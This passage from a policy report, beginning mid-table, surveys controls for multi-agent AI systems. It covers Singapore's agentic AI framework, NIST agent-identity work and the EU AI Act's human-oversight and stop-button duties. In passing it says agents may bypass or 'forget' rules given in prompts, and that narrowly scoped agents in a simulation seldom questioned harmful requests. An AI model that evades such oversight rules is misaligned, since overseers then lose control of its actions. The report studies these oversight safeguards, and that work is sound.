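| Joined logs across companies | A standard for logs within one organisation and a paper on agent identity |
| Cooling-off periods | None |
| Automatic pauses when activity passes a limit | Two proposals and a comparison with stock markets |

Their report gives no figure for how much any of these controls reduces failures. This matters less for controls that ordinary software enforces. For example, a payment system that rejects every amount above $4,000 will do so whatever the agent writes, although the limit itself may be badly chosen. Prompts that encourage disagreement need testing because their effect depends on the model. Joined logs and shared monitoring depend on cooperation between companies that may have reasons to withhold information, so testing these controls within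 one company would show little about whether they work between companies.

### What governments ask for

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the first version of its framework for agentic AI in January 2026 (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). Following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

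In its framework, IMDA asks organisations to limit agents' tools and permissions, divide responsibilities clearly with suppliers, and require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent when there are many. It advises enforcing approvals in software where possible, because agents may bypass or "forget" a rule in a prompt.

The May 2026 version explicitly covers systems of several agents. In one of its examples, a customer service agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks them to protect revenue. It also warns that organisations will find it harder to test systems that include other companies' agents. However, most of its advice is for a single organisation deciding how to use agents, and it does not set up shared logs or identities.

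IMDA recommends running OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, as several agents with narrow roles rather than one with unrestricted access. This limits the damage each agent can do but creates more handoffs. In the simulated consultancy, agents with narrow jobs were also less likely to question a harmful request.

The framework's case studies show that companies use some of these controls, but are weak evidence of how well the controls work. Dayos, a software company, sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person can realistically review each step. An agent handles 60% of the requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and doesn't touch the remaining 10%. Dayos reports how much money this saved but not how often the agent made mistakes.

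US standards work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper proposing a project on identifying software and AI agents and controlling their access, mainly within organisations. The paper imposes no duties.

NIST also asked for information about the security of AI agents. In one response, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against a list of multi-agent risks and concluded that every framework leaves large gaps. The scores are weak evidence, because an AI model helped to draw up the list. Their claim that no framework covers a majority of the risks in any single category is also hard to reconcile with their finding that the best one covers 65.3% of the risks overall.

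The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires that people be able to understand the output of a high-risk AI system, override it, and halt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The listed uses include pricing life and health insurance but not handling car insurance claims, so the duties would probably not apply to the agents in the example.

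The Act's oversight duties are written for an identifiable system with a provider that supplies it and a deployer that uses it. The Act also covers component suppliers, but a repairer's independent agent doesn't fit easily in that category. Even if the duties applied to the insurer, its stop button would halt only its own agents, and the repairer's agent could still order the parts.
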